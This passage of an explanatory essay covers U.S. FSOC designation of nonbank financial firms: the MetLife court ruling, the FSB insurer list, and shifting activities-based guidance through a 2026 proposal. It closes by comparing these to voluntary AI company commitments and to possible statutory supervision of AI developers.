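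The ruling on cost is the most debatable of the three. The listed factors concern danger, and much of the expected expense would have come from holding more capital, which normally makes a firm safer. The Federal Reserve also had not yet written its requirements for MetLife, so the Council would have had to estimate the cost of unknown rules. Collyer answered that the Council had called cost irrelevant rather than postponing the question until the rules existed.

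### Why the ruling made naming harder

Under Collyer's reasoning, the Council would have to show that naming a firm does more good than harm. This is difficult because the result can depend on how likely the firm is to fail. In an invented example, a firm's failure would cost the economy $400 billion, and federal supervision would cost $1 billion a year and halve the chance of failure. If the firm has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, supervision prevents an average loss of $2 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 500, it prevents an average loss of only $400 million a year, which is less than supervision costs.

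Nobody can reliably distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 500 chance that a large, healthy-looking firm will get into financial trouble. An estimate for AIG in 2006 would probably have been low. A firm that opposes designation can also pay experts to dispute the Council's figure, then ask a judge to decide whether it was reasonable.

Soon after the decision, Paul, Weiss' *Resistance Is Not Always Futile* (2016) warned that it could seriously hamper future designations if it stood. Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) described the decision as a framework for other designated companies that wanted to challenge their status.

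The government appealed, arguing in FSOC's *Brief for Appellant* (2016) that the statute accounts for the inherent uncertainty of financial crises and that the guidance had never promised an estimate of likelihood. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017), a legal advocacy group, supported the Council, arguing that the ruling would undermine Congress's plan to regulate dangerous non-banks as well as banks. The Basel Committee's method for banks partly supports the government's position, because it also measures the damage a failure would cause, not how likely it is.

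In January 2018, the new administration dropped the appeal, so no higher court decided whether Collyer was right. Her opinion does not bind other judges, but in 2019 the Council adopted much of her reasoning as its own policy.

In January 2016, while its court challenge was pending, MetLife announced a plan to separate much of its American retail business, partly because of the capital requirements that designation might bring. Its response was therefore more like GE Capital's than their different routes off the list suggest.

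### The international list of insurers

The Financial Stability Board, which publishes the list of banks, began a similar list of insurers in 2013. The first nine included AIG, MetLife and Prudential. The board suspended the list from the start of 2020, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Financial Stability Board Welcomes Insurance Holistic Framework*. It discontinued the list in December 2022 and reaffirmed that decision after another review (FSB, 2025).

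The replacement is the Holistic Framework of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS). Every year supervisors collect data on individual insurers and the whole sector. They discuss possible risks together, agree on how to respond and report the results to the board. The IAIS also checks whether countries have adopted its supervisory standards. Supervisors can still watch an insurer closely without having to publicly name it as one of the most dangerous in the world.

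This method can detect a risk that many medium-sized insurers share, such as a common investment that would lose value in a recession, which a list of the largest companies would easily miss. According to IAIS (2022), the board decided that the framework was a more effective way to deal with systemic risk than naming insurers. That judgement is still uncertain, because the board made it in consultation with the association and the framework has not yet faced a crisis on the scale of 2008.

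The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has since returned to naming insurers, but for a narrower purpose. insurancebiz.co.za's *IAIS welcomes release of the FSB's first list of insurers* reports that the board now publishes a list of insurers that must meet standards for *resolution planning*, or preparing for an orderly failure. Each plan has to cover a particular company, so a list of names is hard to avoid.

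### Firms or activities

The Council has changed its policy on designation several times. Its 2019 guidance prioritized an activities-based approach, which starts with a risky product or practice rather than a firm. The Council removed that priority in 2023 and proposed restoring it in March 2026. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) compares the three versions.

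| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities before firms | Yes | No fixed order | Yes |
| Benefits must justify costs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Council assesses the likelihood of distress | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

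If many hedge funds borrowed heavily to buy the same bonds, the Council would, under the 2026 proposal, first assess what could trigger losses, how they would spread, how large they might be and whether they could seriously damage the economy. If this raised concerns, it would ask the agencies that regulate the funds, their lenders or the bond market to act, and could ask an agency to reply in writing with a plan. It would consider designating a particular fund only if these measures were not enough.

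Even then, the Council would first identify steps that the fund or its regulators could take to remove the threat, and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days. A firm could make changes like GE Capital's before being named. When estimating the benefits of designation, the Council would assess how likely the firm was to fall into distress, but it would not have to show that distress was likely.

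Supporters of regulating activities point out that a rule for everyone who makes the same trade does not put one firm at a disadvantage. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes a concern that firms outside the list could keep offering the same products without the added costs. Business might then move to them. An activity rule also covers small firms that are dangerous only as a group, which a list of large firms would miss.

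But the Council can't make the rules itself. Its formal recommendations to other agencies are not binding, and an agency may disagree or have no authority over the firms. The activity-based approach also works less well when the danger comes from how one company combines its businesses. A regulator might find an insurer's policies, borrowing and derivatives each acceptable, and miss that trouble in one could drain cash from the others.

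In 2023 the Council argued that it could respond better to threats, whatever their source, if it no longer put regulating activities ahead of naming firms. It named no firm in the 14 months between then and the next change of administration, so the hurdles set in 2019 were not the only reason the list stayed empty. Officials may have found no suitable firm, or may have expected another long lawsuit.

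The 2026 proposal would "lengthen and narrow" the path to designation, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). The Council would also consider whether regulation was holding back economic growth, which it now regards as a foundation of financial stability. Members unanimously approved the proposal for public comment. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) reports that the Council was still working to finalise it in July. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on it at the September meeting.

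### Large firms that the Council never named

All four designated firms were insurers or finance companies. The Council has never designated an asset manager or a hedge fund. It looked into large asset managers after 2013, but in July 2014 it told its staff to focus on the industry's products and activities.

Asset managers have a good argument against designation. When a fund's investments lose value, the clients bear the loss, so the manager does not need capital to cover it as a bank would. If a manager goes out of business, another can usually take over its funds. But many clients may withdraw their money at once, forcing funds to sell investments into a falling market. The Council considered this kind of forced selling at MetLife too. More capital at the management company would do little to prevent it. Rules on how quickly clients can withdraw would address the problem more directly,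 and they could apply to every fund.

The argument is weaker for hedge funds that borrow heavily. Their lenders can lose money if a fund collapses, and a single fund can be large enough to disrupt a market. Supporters of designation want to keep the power for such cases, especially where no other agency can see or limit the fund's total borrowing.

The fund industry has taken the other side. ICI, the main association of American investment funds, welcomed the new proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). It also supported the FSOC Improvement Act, a bill that would require the Council to consider other remedies before designating a firm. ICI has an obvious interest in making designation difficult, because the Council could name companies it represents next, but that does not refute the argument about who bears a fund's losses.

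### How far this applies to AI

Designation imposed costs on the named firm that its competitors did not pay, so MetLife sued and GE Capital restructured. An AI company that dislikes a voluntary list can decline to sign, or sign and not follow through, without going to court or selling a division. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the White House accord, and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish the framework it had promised.

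The AI lists have probably not emptied because a company gains little by withdrawing from a text that nobody enforces, and withdrawing might attract bad publicity. Inflection is still on the Seoul list, even though most of its staff left before the company signed. The American list of non-banks lost its members because membership was expensive, so an AI list that keeps all its members may require very little of them.

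The comparison is closer where governments place burdens on particular developers. The export controls of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models off the market while competing models stayed on sale. Dario Amodei's call for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models resembles the complaint about firms that escape designation.

Compulsory supervision of a named AI developer in the United States would very likely end up in court. If the judge followed Collyer, the agency would have to weigh the cost to the company against the harm that supervision would prevent. That would be even harder to do for an AI developer than for an insurer, because regulators can study many failed financial firms but have no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is.

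Congress could avoid much of this dispute by writing a measurable test into the statute, such as training compute or research spending, so that the agency would only have to show that the company met it. The European AI Act already works this way for models above its compute threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but that decision depends more on judgement, so a developer would have more to contest. European courts would, however, apply their own standards, not Collyer's.
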